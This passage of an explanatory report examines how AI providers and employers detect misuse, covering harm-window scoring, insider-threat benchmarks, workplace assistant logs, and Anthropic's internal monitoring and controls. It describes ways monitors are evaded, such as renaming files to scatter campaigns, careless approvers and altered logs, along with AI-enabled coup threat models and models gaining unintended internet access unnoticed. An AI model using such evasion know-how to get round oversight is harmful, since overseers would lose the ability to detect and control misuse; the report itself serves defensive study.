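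### When a flag comes too early

Brown and colleagues treat earlier refusals as better. Pramod and colleagues point out that a flag can also come too early, before the AI agent has done anything harmful. For each transcript, they mark a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful act until it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window.

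With the false positive rate capped at 10%, most of the monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the conversations in which a user had split up a harmful task, but the first flag fell within the harm window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. Many early flags responded to preparatory steps, so they were not necessarily unreasonable. In a sample of 21 early flags, only one came before any harmful content.

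The difference matters more when a campaign is spread over several accounts. The opening request may contain no evidence of the plan, as with the appeal for Northgate Relief. A monitor that refuses it gets a perfect time-to-detection score, but would probably refuse honest charity workers as well.

Pramod and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent refuses the harmful request. Most monitors told to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These flags are unnecessary for blocking, because the agent has already prevented the harm, but they might help detect campaigns, since repeated refusals are one sign of probing. A provider therefore can't say what counts as a false positive until it decides whether a flag should stop a request or only add to the evidence.

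### What simulated traffic cannot establish

None of these tests measured how a monitor performs on a live service. Azarafrooz says that a CSTM-Bench score supports no claim about rates in real traffic. Part of the reason is that real misuse is probably much rarer than in the test by Brown and colleagues, which used at most 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. A large service would need a false positive rate far below 1%. A test of this size can hardly measure such a rate, because at 0.01% their example of 27,200 benign conversations would produce only about three false alarms.

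The innocent traffic was also too easy to distinguish from the attacks in some respects. The simulated attackers were solving security puzzles. On a real service, thousands of students work on such puzzles with their teachers' approval, and their requests would land in the same clusters as an attacker's. Coding agents fixing ordinary software are much easier to tell apart from attackers than those students would be.

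Real users also repeat their own and each other's requests, and Sun and colleagues expect live traffic to contain a huge number of harmless repeats. TwinGate's first check exists largely to keep these from causing false blocks, but the researchers removed duplicates from the TwinGate data, so the main test did not measure how well the check does this.

The simulated attacks may have been too uniform. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, one program wrote all the subtasks, and the same file names recur across agents in the published examples. This repetition makes the requests easier to group, and the testers found that changing the names could scatter a campaign over several clusters. It is therefore unclear how much of the measured recall depended on habits that a careful attacker would avoid. TwinGate was tested against an unfamiliar way of splitting tasks, but the model that split them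 was closely related to one used in training. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, one model, Gemma 4, completed every conversation and simulated the tools.

A provider can partly fill these gaps by running a monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything. Reviewers could then check how many of the flagged cases are real misuse. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many campaigns the monitor missed. The provider could have testers run their own campaigns amid real traffic and count how many the monitor catches, but the result would apply only to the kinds of campaign the testers thought to imitate.

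## Detecting insider misuse in workplaces that use AI

An employer monitoring its own staff has an advantage over an AI provider because it usually knows who holds each login, what job that person does and who their colleagues are. It rarely has to guess whether two accounts belong to the same person. But an insider already has permission to open the files, so the employer has to judge whether they had a good reason to do so, which access logs don't record.

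### Misuse through permitted requests

Many companies give staff an AI assistant that answers questions by searching the company's emails, documents and databases. Microsoft says its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. Those permissions can be broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group permissions that nobody has reviewed in years.

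Much of this material used to be protected because it took effort to find. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter overly curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated.

Suppose a sales analyst plans to join a competitor and wants to take the customer list along. Requesting a few extra customer briefings every morning would be much harder to notice than requesting the whole list at once, because preparing briefings is what the assistant is for. Another employee might ask for summaries of files outside their own work, such as a different department's pay review, and the assistant will provide them if the permissions are loose enough.

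### What each log misses

The employer has to reconstruct such activity from several logs, which cover different parts of it.

| Log | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the employee asked and what the assistant replied | The files behind the reply, and any purpose the employee didn't mention |
| Retrieval | The records and passages that the assistant fetched | Files that the employee opened without the assistant |
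| File access | Which files someone opened, and when | What the employee wanted to know, and sometimes which employee the assistant was working for |
| Browser and device | Visits to AI websites, copies to removable drives | Anything on a personal phone or home computer |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging an AI application's activity from the first prompt onwards and grouping prompts by meaning and apparent intent. To detect insiders, an employer also has to combine the logs. An employee might type only "prepare me for tomorrow's calls", while the retrieval log lists the 16 customer records behind the answer. The file log alone can be misleading. An assistant may search forty files to answer one ordinary question, which makes it look as if the employee opened them all. It may also answer from a search index without opening any files.

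Some employers may not have these logs. Microsoft tells administrators to turn on auditing, if they haven't already, to see how staff use Copilot. In *Deploy One-Click DLP and IRM Policies from DSPM for AI*, Microsoft acknowledges that sensitive data now passes through AI tools that traditional insider-risk policies were not designed to cover.

Personal accounts and unapproved tools leave a larger gap. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by the security vendor Netskope which found that almost a third of workers use AI covertly at work. If an employee types customer details into a personal chatbot account on a phone, the employer's prompt log won't include it. The chatbot's provider has the conversation, but may not know who employs the user or whose customers they are. File-access logs are still useful in such cases because they may show that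 the employee opened the customer files.

### Twelve records a day

To notice a gradual change, an employer needs a baseline for each person. Suppose a sales analyst retrieves an average of 12 customer records a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of day-to-day variation) of 4. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the analyst will retrieve at least 16 records, one standard deviation above average, on about one day in six, so a single day at 16 doesn't justify an investigation.

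Now suppose the analyst averages 16 a day over 25 working days. Averages vary less than single days because high and low days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, the standard error, which is the typical variation of a 25-day average, is

4 / √25 = 0.8

The average is 4 records above the baseline, or 4 / 0.8 = 5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 3.5 million such periods. The employer can be confident that something has changed, even though no single day looked unusual. By then the analyst has retrieved 100 more records than normal.

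But working days are rarely independent. A big sales campaign, for example, can keep an analyst busy for a fortnight. Suppose the correlation between one day's count and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further day. The standard error then rises to about 1.35, and the same average is only about three standard errors above the baseline. An average that high would occur by chance about once in 700 periods, so an employer with 5,000 such staff would get around seven false alarms every five weeks.

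A slower insider is harder to catch. If the analyst takes d extra records a day, the average reaches five standard errors after about (5 × 4 / d)² days. With four extra records a day, that is 25 days. With one, it is 400 days, by which time the analyst has 400 extra records instead of 100. If the employer keeps updating the baseline, it may never notice, because the baseline gradually rises to include the extra records. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes outdated as people's jobs change.

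The employer also can't tell from the calculation why the number rose. If a manager assigns the analyst a third more customers, the daily average goes from 12 to 16 and the result is again five standard errors. An insider who stays at 12 a day but replaces some of the usual customers with more valuable ones doesn't raise the average.

### Colleagues, context and a combined score

Comparing the analyst with colleagues in the same role helps in some cases. If the whole team went from 12 to 16 records in the same month, the likely cause is a busy season. A peer baseline also covers new employees, who have no history of their own. But it can hide a real change, because if colleagues normally retrieve between 10 and 20 records, an analyst who rises from 12 to 16 is still typical of the team. Some people, such as a company's only payroll manager, have no peers to be compared with.

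Where the law on monitoring employees allows it, giving the monitor access to project records would make the new assignment easy to recognise. The employer could then check whether the extra records belong to the newly assigned customers. A resignation makes the same rise in access more worrying, since people who are leaving may want to take something with them. But they also open old files to write handover notes, so a resignation should draw attention to unusual access without counting as evidence of theft.

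A risk score combines these signals. Some invented figures illustrate how much context matters. Suppose half of all employees who steal customer data show a sustained rise in retrieval, as do 1% of honest employees, mostly because their work has changed. A thief is then 50 times as likely as an honest employee to show a rise. If one in 5,000 employees is stealing data, an employee with such a rise has only about a 1% chance of being a thief. If one in 200 departing employees is stealing data, the chance for a departing employee with the same rise is about 20%. The 1% rate among honest employees matters far more here than the one-in-3.5-million chance from the previous calculation, which accounted only for random variation.

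Detection also depends on how a score combines different days. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) observes that insider activity is often concentrated in a few very unusual periods, and combines the scores of those periods into one for the whole campaign. This works well for detecting an employee who copies a thousand files the night before leaving, but it would do little to detect the analyst, whose activity is never very unusual on any one day.

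### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely share records of their employees' behaviour, so most researchers test insider detection on simulated data. The standard dataset is CERT, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData created for a US defence research programme. It simulates 500 days of logins, emails, web visits and file use in a large organisation.

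In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer generate synthetic data on insider misuse by simulating employees. Each employee has relationships, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and these influence one another. When colleagues lose their jobs, for example, an employee becomes less satisfied and less punctual. The researchers then add a few insiders who follow scripts. One uploads documents to Dropbox after a round of layoffs, and another logs into someone else's computer and emails files home over three months.

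The dataset's makers acknowledge that simulated data can show that a system finds the employees who use USB drives most often, but not that those employees are more likely to be malicious, because that depends on what the makers assumed about insiders. The simulation also draws innocent employees' behaviour at random from set patterns, and Google researchers who built a detector for their own company consider it far more predictable than the behaviour of real staff. If a simulation never gives an honest employee a sudden new assignment, it can't be used to test whether a detector would raise a false alarm about one.

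The version of the CERT dataset also makes a large difference to results. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version 6.2, which has 5 insiders among 4,000 users. It concludes that the easier version has inflated the published results.

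*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a recall of 81.4% per person and a precision of 57.6% on version 4.2 of the CERT dataset. The system caught 57 of the 70 insiders and also flagged 42 innocent people. Precision is this high partly because one in 14 employees in the simulated company is a malicious insider. With the same recall and false-positive rate on version 6.2, where insiders are much rarer, the system would flag about 180 innocent people and catch four insiders. The paper also mistakenly calls the simulated CERT data "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", and so presents this test as evidence that the method works outside a simulation.

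Testing methods can inflate results further. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) criticises studies that generate extra examples of rare attacks before splitting the data into training and test sets, because near-copies of the test cases then end up in the training data. According to the review, this is the most common defect in detection research.

### Two tests on real company data

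Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, had access to the records of about 5,500 employees at a company they could not name. Software on each workstation recorded logins, file use, emails, printing and web visits, about 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate team then added invented insider activity, based on past cases, to some of these employees' records. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The data for September 2012 contained 13 planted insiders, who were active on 98 "user-days" (one person's activity on one day), about 0.08% of the total.

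The project, called PRODIGAL, tried many detectors. Some ranked each person's activity over a whole month by how suspicious it was, and others ranked user-days, meaning one person's activity on one day. These three September results are for user-days.

| Detector | AUC | Planted days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each day with the person's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
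| Compares each day with everyone else's that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Looks for a leader who recruits others to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

For a team that can read only a few hundred cases, the comparison with other employees was much more useful than the personal baseline. Senator and colleagues found that the personal baseline gave the best results overall, and it had the highest AUC of the three. But an analyst who read its top 500 cases would have found only 3 of the 98 planted days, and would have had to read 5,000, or roughly 4% of everyone's working days, to find 72. A detector can have a high AUC if it ranks planted days above most ordinary ones, even if thousands of ordinary days still come first.

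The third detector did best at the top of the list because its designers had foreseen a similar plot, but it excluded 33 of the planted days because they didn't fit its assumptions. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues later tested a combination of detectors on eight months of data, using scenarios that the developers had not foreseen. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* extended the work to 16 months. Both papers report that the combination could detect a large variety of such scenarios.

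The 2013 study also supports combining weak signals. Removing the 29 measures that varied least across employees lowered the AUC of the personal-baseline detector from 0.970 to 0.793. An analyst who watched only a few obvious signs, such as heavy printing, would have missed most of what made the planted insiders unusual.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent detector, which Google has used since 2018 and tested on its own workforce. It estimates whether a particular employee would be expected to open a particular file. One neural network turns the employee's role and working relationships into an embedding, using shared meetings, code reviews and managers. Another makes an embedding of the file from the list of people who opened it before. The further apart the two embeddings are, the more suspicious the access.

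Google had too few real cases to train on, so the researchers created artificial ones by pairing employees at random with files that other people had opened. They prove that a detector trained this way ranks accesses by

P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

where a is access to a file and c is the employee's context. A low value is suspicious. Suppose a chip design accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all file accesses at a company, but 1 in 100 of those by its chip engineers. The ratio for an engineer is 100. For a lawyer whose colleagues open it once in a million accesses, it is 0.01. A file that few people open is therefore not suspicious in itself, as long as the right people open it.

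The system then adds up how unusual each person's accesses were over a week, counting only the most unusual one in each group of similar accesses, so that opening 200 related files doesn't produce a huge score. It also ignores an access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar files at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. That would prevent many false alarms when a whole team gets a new assignment, but not when one person does.

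For the test, 15 employees volunteered to act as insiders for two weeks. They looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for new devices or unpublished AI research. Google has a workforce of more than 100,000, and with ten investigations a day it would have found three or four of the volunteers. That is a recall per insider of 20% to 27%, if reviewers recognised every insider they investigated, as the researchers assumed. Nearly all of the 140 investigations over the two weeks would have concerned people who were not part of the exercise. The advertised false positive rate of less than 0.01% is the share of the workforce investigated each day.

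Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files that belong to their own work. It would probably not flag the sales analyst's extra customer records, and an employer would need a baseline for access volume to detect them. Facade also relies on human working relationships, so it doesn't cover AI agents. If a workplace AI assistant opens files under its own identity, the employer first has to trace each access back to the person who asked for it.

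### Language models as detectors

Researchers have also tried using language models to read the logs. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports a recall of 96.8%, a false positive rate of 4.8% and a precision of 96.3% on version 4.2 of the CERT dataset. Those three figures are consistent only if more than half of the test cases were misuse. On version 5.2, it reports a recall of 94.7% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. If the 4.8% false positive rate from version 4.2 held for individual people in version 6.2, the system would flag about 190 innocent employees alongside the five insiders, a precision below 3%.

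*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on synthetic log entries, of which 381 were ordinary and four showed an insider threat. Both models found all four threats, but one had a false positive rate slightly above 10%, or about 40 false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labeled every entry harmless would have been right 99% of the time.

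Other researchers have used language models to build harder tests. *Chimera* (2025) simulates a month of work at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with 15 kinds of insider attack. Flynt (2026) notes in *OrgForge-IT* that existing detection methods reached an average F₁ of 0.83 on Chimera's data, compared with 0.99 on CERT. F₁ combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best score. The drop suggests that the methods had partly learned patterns specific to the CERT simulation. Chimera is also a simulation, so detection could be harder still in real workplaces.

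Flynt built a different test because a company's records can contradict each other when language models invent all of them. In *OrgForge-IT*, an ordinary program determines what happens over 51 simulated days, and language models write only the messages. The three insiders are a careless one who leaves a password in some code, a disgruntled one who reads other departments' files, and a malicious one who copies files over several days. Only 106 of the 2,904 records show misuse.

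Ten language models first sorted the records for suspicious activity and then gave a verdict on each suspect. Some reached a perfect F₁ of 1.0 on the verdicts, and others got 0.80. But models with the same verdict score differed about 100-fold in how often they raised alarms about ordinary activity. A company that chose a model by its verdict score alone could get far more alarms than it can handle.

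The test also exposed two problems with combining evidence. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in under that employee's name. The weaker models detected the attack but classified the victim as a culprit. A rule that required two kinds of suspicious signal before raising an alarm always missed the careless employee, who produced only one. The test has only three insiders, so a perfect score means little. Some of the records also contain unusually helpful clues. For instance, when the malicious insider moves the copied files out, the log includes the day the copying began.

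### Products and known cases

Microsoft's monitoring product, Purview Insider Risk Management, follows much the same steps. According to Microsoft's *insider risk management policy templates*, an administrator chooses a template that defines which activities count as risk indicators and how the software scores them. One template covers data theft by departing users. The software replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

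Microsoft also offers a policy for risky AI use that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and ChatGPT Enterprise. It detects risky prompts and replies that contain sensitive information, and a reviewer sees the two together. Activity in the web versions of other AI tools can also trigger a policy. The results contribute to an employee's overall risk level, which the employer can use to restrict that person's access automatically.

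Microsoft says the product correlates various signals to identify potential malicious or inadvertent risks. This is the vendor's description of what the software is meant to do. An employer could test it with volunteers who imitate insiders, as Google did.

Few cases of employees deliberately misusing a workplace assistant appear to be public. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He named no companies, and Zenity sells protection against the problem. His description also fits employees who found the information by accident, like the fictional worker in the video that prompted the article, who learns that she is about to lose her job when she asks Copilot for help with her goals.

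In a better-documented incident from early 2026, a software fault caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails marked confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite settings that should have prevented it. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

Employers have good reasons to deal with misuse quietly, and those without prompt logs may never find out that an assistant was involved, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that misuse is rare. It also leaves researchers without real examples to compare with their simulated insiders. The CERT data and the 2013 PRODIGAL test predate workplace assistants, and Facade doesn't use the content of what people open, so none of the three shows how much an employer would gain by reading its employees' prompts.

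## Insider misuse at the companies that build AI

Some staff at AI companies can use models that are stronger or less restricted than anything the public gets. A few of them also run the monitoring that is supposed to catch misuse.

Companies usually use their newest models internally before releasing them, for weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some models never reach the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

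Staff may also have access to model versions with fewer safeguards, because safety researchers need to learn what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Others work with customers' conversations or with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The people who run the monitoring system could raise the threshold for an alert, exempt an account or delete a record.

### Misuse, theft and snooping

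An employee can misuse a model's abilities, for example by getting an unrestricted model to help break into a bank. Employees can also steal the model by copying its weights, and then run it where the company can't see. A third kind of misconduct is snooping on users, such as looking up an ex-partner's conversations with the chatbot.

A control against one kind of insider misuse may do nothing about the others. The weights of a large model can take up several terabytes, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If a model took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day (both figures are invented), a thief would need 200 days to copy it, which would give the company time to notice. But a long conversation takes up perhaps 20 kilobytes, so the limit would not stop an insider who snoops on conversations or only wants the model's answers.

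To detect snooping, the company needs a record of which employee opened which conversation, and why. A reviewer who opens a conversation that no alert pointed to would stand out, but the record would not show that a reviewer knows the owner of a flagged account.

In April 2026, Anthropic dealt with a case that involved misuse of a model's abilities but no theft of weights or access to customer data. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after this means of access had been open for several weeks. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) also covered a report that a group had accessed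 Mythos Preview with a contractor's credentials, which may be the same incident.

### Logs that cover privileged staff

Logs can reveal an employee's forbidden requests only if they cover the internal tools the employee uses. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced about 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

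Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with a Claude model. The model rated 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757. Those were probably safety work too, but if a researcher had been malicious, their transcripts would have been in that group.

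Even a complete log would not record what an employee does with a stolen copy of the model run elsewhere. It would also be little help in catching a researcher whose forbidden requests look just like the assigned ones.

### Records that the watched person cannot alter

An administrator who misuses a model may be able to edit the log afterwards. A common way to expose such edits is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The system gives each log entry rᵢ a fingerprint hᵢ that also depends on the one before it:

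hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If the administrator rewrites entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate those fingerprints, so someone outside the administrator's control has to keep copies of them. If the system sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the past hour's entries without leaving a mismatch.

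A hash chain can reveal that an insider altered or deleted log entries, but not that he prevented an entry from being written. Anthropic's log of flagged requests would have passed this check during those eleven months, because the missing requests had never entered it. A company can look for such gaps by comparing independent counts. If its servers answered 1,000,000 requests in a day and the log contains 998,000, the company should find out why the other 2,000 are missing.

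Insiders might also tamper with the model itself. In the October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it now signs all its internal token traffic, as part of a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal an insider who secretly swaps in an altered model. The check would miss someone who asks the approved model for forbidden help, or who corrupted the model during training, before the company approved the weights. So far the signing has caught one harmless glitch.

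### Second approvals, outside reviewers and reports about leaders

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. This makes it harder for an engineer to steal a model alone, and the approver may notice a suspicious request. The control fails if the two collude, or if an executive pressures a subordinate to approve a request.

Approval by a colleague can also fail through habit. Anthropic's staff often have to approve commands before Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs them. The company says these reviews appear weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and stop being careful. Someone who approves forty honest requests from colleagues every week may well become careless in the same way.

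A security team can also ignore an alert about one of its own members. Reviewers who answer to someone else could discover this, but only if they choose which records to examine, because the team could otherwise withhold the relevant ones. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its August risk report with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web says the review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that would have told readers a lot about its models. A reviewer with only the public version could not have judged what was missing. However, Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, so it is hardly an independent reviewer.

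Staff who suspect senior people of misconduct need to be able to tell someone who does not report to those people. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. If the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive, although the board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. The procedure covers only breaches of this policy, so it may not apply to an executive who misuses a model in some other way.

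A channel for reporting misuse works best against a leader who needs other people's help, because one of them may object. It would probably miss a leader who can act alone.

### Whether to cover everyone

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the people most likely to try this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

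Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did these people's work would remove that obstacle. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has given them a secret loyalty, or if only a few people can use the strongest ones. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access with several parties.

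A plot would also be harder to detect if an executive could use copies of an internal model instead of employees. Each employee is a possible witness, and without them there may be none. If the logs also exclude executives, there might be no evidence at all. AI may not be capable of this yet, but a company would need to set up logs that cover executives before it has a model that powerful.

Monitoring everyone has drawbacks, including lost research time. When Anthropic searched for misuse on its testing platforms, about 95% of the high-risk transcripts came from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. A monitor that treated each of these as a possible crime would mostly interrupt safety researchers. Dividing a company into closed compartments can also slow work. Anthropic built prototypes of highly secured environments partly to measure the loss of productivity, but its October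 update gives no figure. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

Staff may also trust their employer less if it records everything they do, and the records could expose whistleblowers. Suppose 400 employees are allowed to open a report on a safety incident, and nine of them did so in the week before a newspaper described it. Anyone who can search the access records could narrow the suspects from 400 to nine. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, but a promise of anonymity is less reliable if executives can search the logs and use a system built to monitor them to identify their critics.

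A company could limit these drawbacks by keeping the most detailed records only for its most dangerous systems. It could also log every search of the records and require managers to get approval from outside their chain of command before searching. The case for exempting executives is weak, because covering so few people takes little extra effort and they are best placed to get around the other controls.

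### What Anthropic has done and what it has promised

The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's August account of failures in its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore know more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about other companies', but this does not mean Anthropic's controls are worse.

| Measure | Status at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Second approval for access to weights | In place by February 2026 |
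| Central security logs with automatic detection of unusual activity | In place by February 2026 |
| After-the-fact monitoring of most internal use of AI agents | In place by August 2026 |
| Signing of internal token traffic | In place by October 2026 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI checks for concerning behaviour by insiders | Goal for 1 January 2027 |
| Controls on every insider, up to the chief executive | Recommended to the industry, with no commitment to do it alone |

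The last row applies once AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then determine how fast AI advances.

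Anthropic set the January goal itself, but it describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It calls the aim "eyes on everything", but the goal covers only critical AI development, so it might not cover an executive who used a model to plan a political campaign. The timing is also tight, because Anthropic thinks its models could reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027.

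Anthropic's current protections do not cover some of the insiders who could do the most damage. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that the security standard for its stronger models must protect against. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic admits that defending against them would take more security than it has achieved.

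Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists two measures that might have helped: a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and a system that learns normal activity and flags departures from it. Both were candidates for a set of ambitious security projects in February, but Anthropic chose two others. It may have pursued the vetting trial and the detection system elsewhere.

Theft of weights has received more attention than misuse by authorised staff. Anthropic's policy refers to the five security levels in a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, and suggests roughly the fourth for the most capable models. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to protect weights against insiders, for instance through background checks.

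### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic has published more detail about how it monitors its employees' use of Claude Code. As of February, a language model examined at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. If 10% of these actions were chosen at random, a session with 20 of them would have about an 88% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each check also covers the agent's earlier actions in that session.

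The monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms and summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

However, Anthropic designed this monitor to catch an AI that misbehaves. If an employee tells Claude Code to do something malicious and it obeys, the monitor may not flag the AI's behavior. A small minority of employees had also opted out of monitoring, for example because they used Claude Code with customer data that the monitor could not yet keep private enough. This avoided exposing the data to the monitor, but it also meant that an employee could snoop on it without being caught by the monitor.

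Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though stopping employees who do so on purpose is harder.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on four sets of examples, and recall per example ranged from 91% to 100%. Outside researchers supplied two of the sets, but Anthropic reported the results itself. The 100% recall on real, hand-edited sessions came from only five examples. A monitor that catches 55% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of catching all five. More importantly, the tests measured whether the monitor detects harmful actions by an AI, so they don't show how often it would catch a human insider.

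In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would notice serious problems even with its AI systems. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic could learn more from an exercise like Google's, in which employees volunteered to act as insiders. An AI company could ask a researcher, an administrator and an executive to misuse a harmless test model, without warning the people who review the alerts. That would measure the share of misuse by those kinds of insider that the company detects, though volunteers might behave differently from a real insider who fears losing their job.

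Outside review has been limited so far. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an external review of the company's risk reports, but it did not demand one for the August report. Anthropic also plans to commission a review roughly once a year of whether it followed the procedures in its own policy, but that review will not assess whether the procedures worked.

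Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. How much they help against insider misuse will depend on whether they can examine the logs of senior staff and publish what they find.

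## From alert to enforcement

After an alert about a customer or an employee, someone still has to decide whether the activity is misuse, who else is involved and what to do about it. Few cases get that much attention. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so automated systems almost certainly handled most of them.

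### From one blocked request to a network

One of the fuller investigations in Anthropic's September 2026 report began in May, when the company's biology filter blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

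The first step after an alert is triage, or deciding which cases deserve a person's time. Anthropic could have closed one case because the filter had blocked every exchange connected with the application. It kept investigating because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

A score can help with triage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes one that Anthropic developed for hacking cases. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three things: how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could result. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. If a beginner accidentally got a coding agent to produce a self-spreading attack program, a formula that multiplied by intent would score the case zero. Adding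 the factors still gives the case a score above zero, but it can also give a worrying score to a student with no bad intentions.

Next, investigators read selected conversations and search for related accounts. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of the requests. But its developers also used Claude to build the platform, through accounts outside that service, where they referred to academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the safety filter's blocks.

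A search for related accounts can turn up a lot of harmless activity. In another case in the same report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. The links helped identify the group, but those eight accounts were not evidence of weapons development. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the group but does not say whether it banned all nine.

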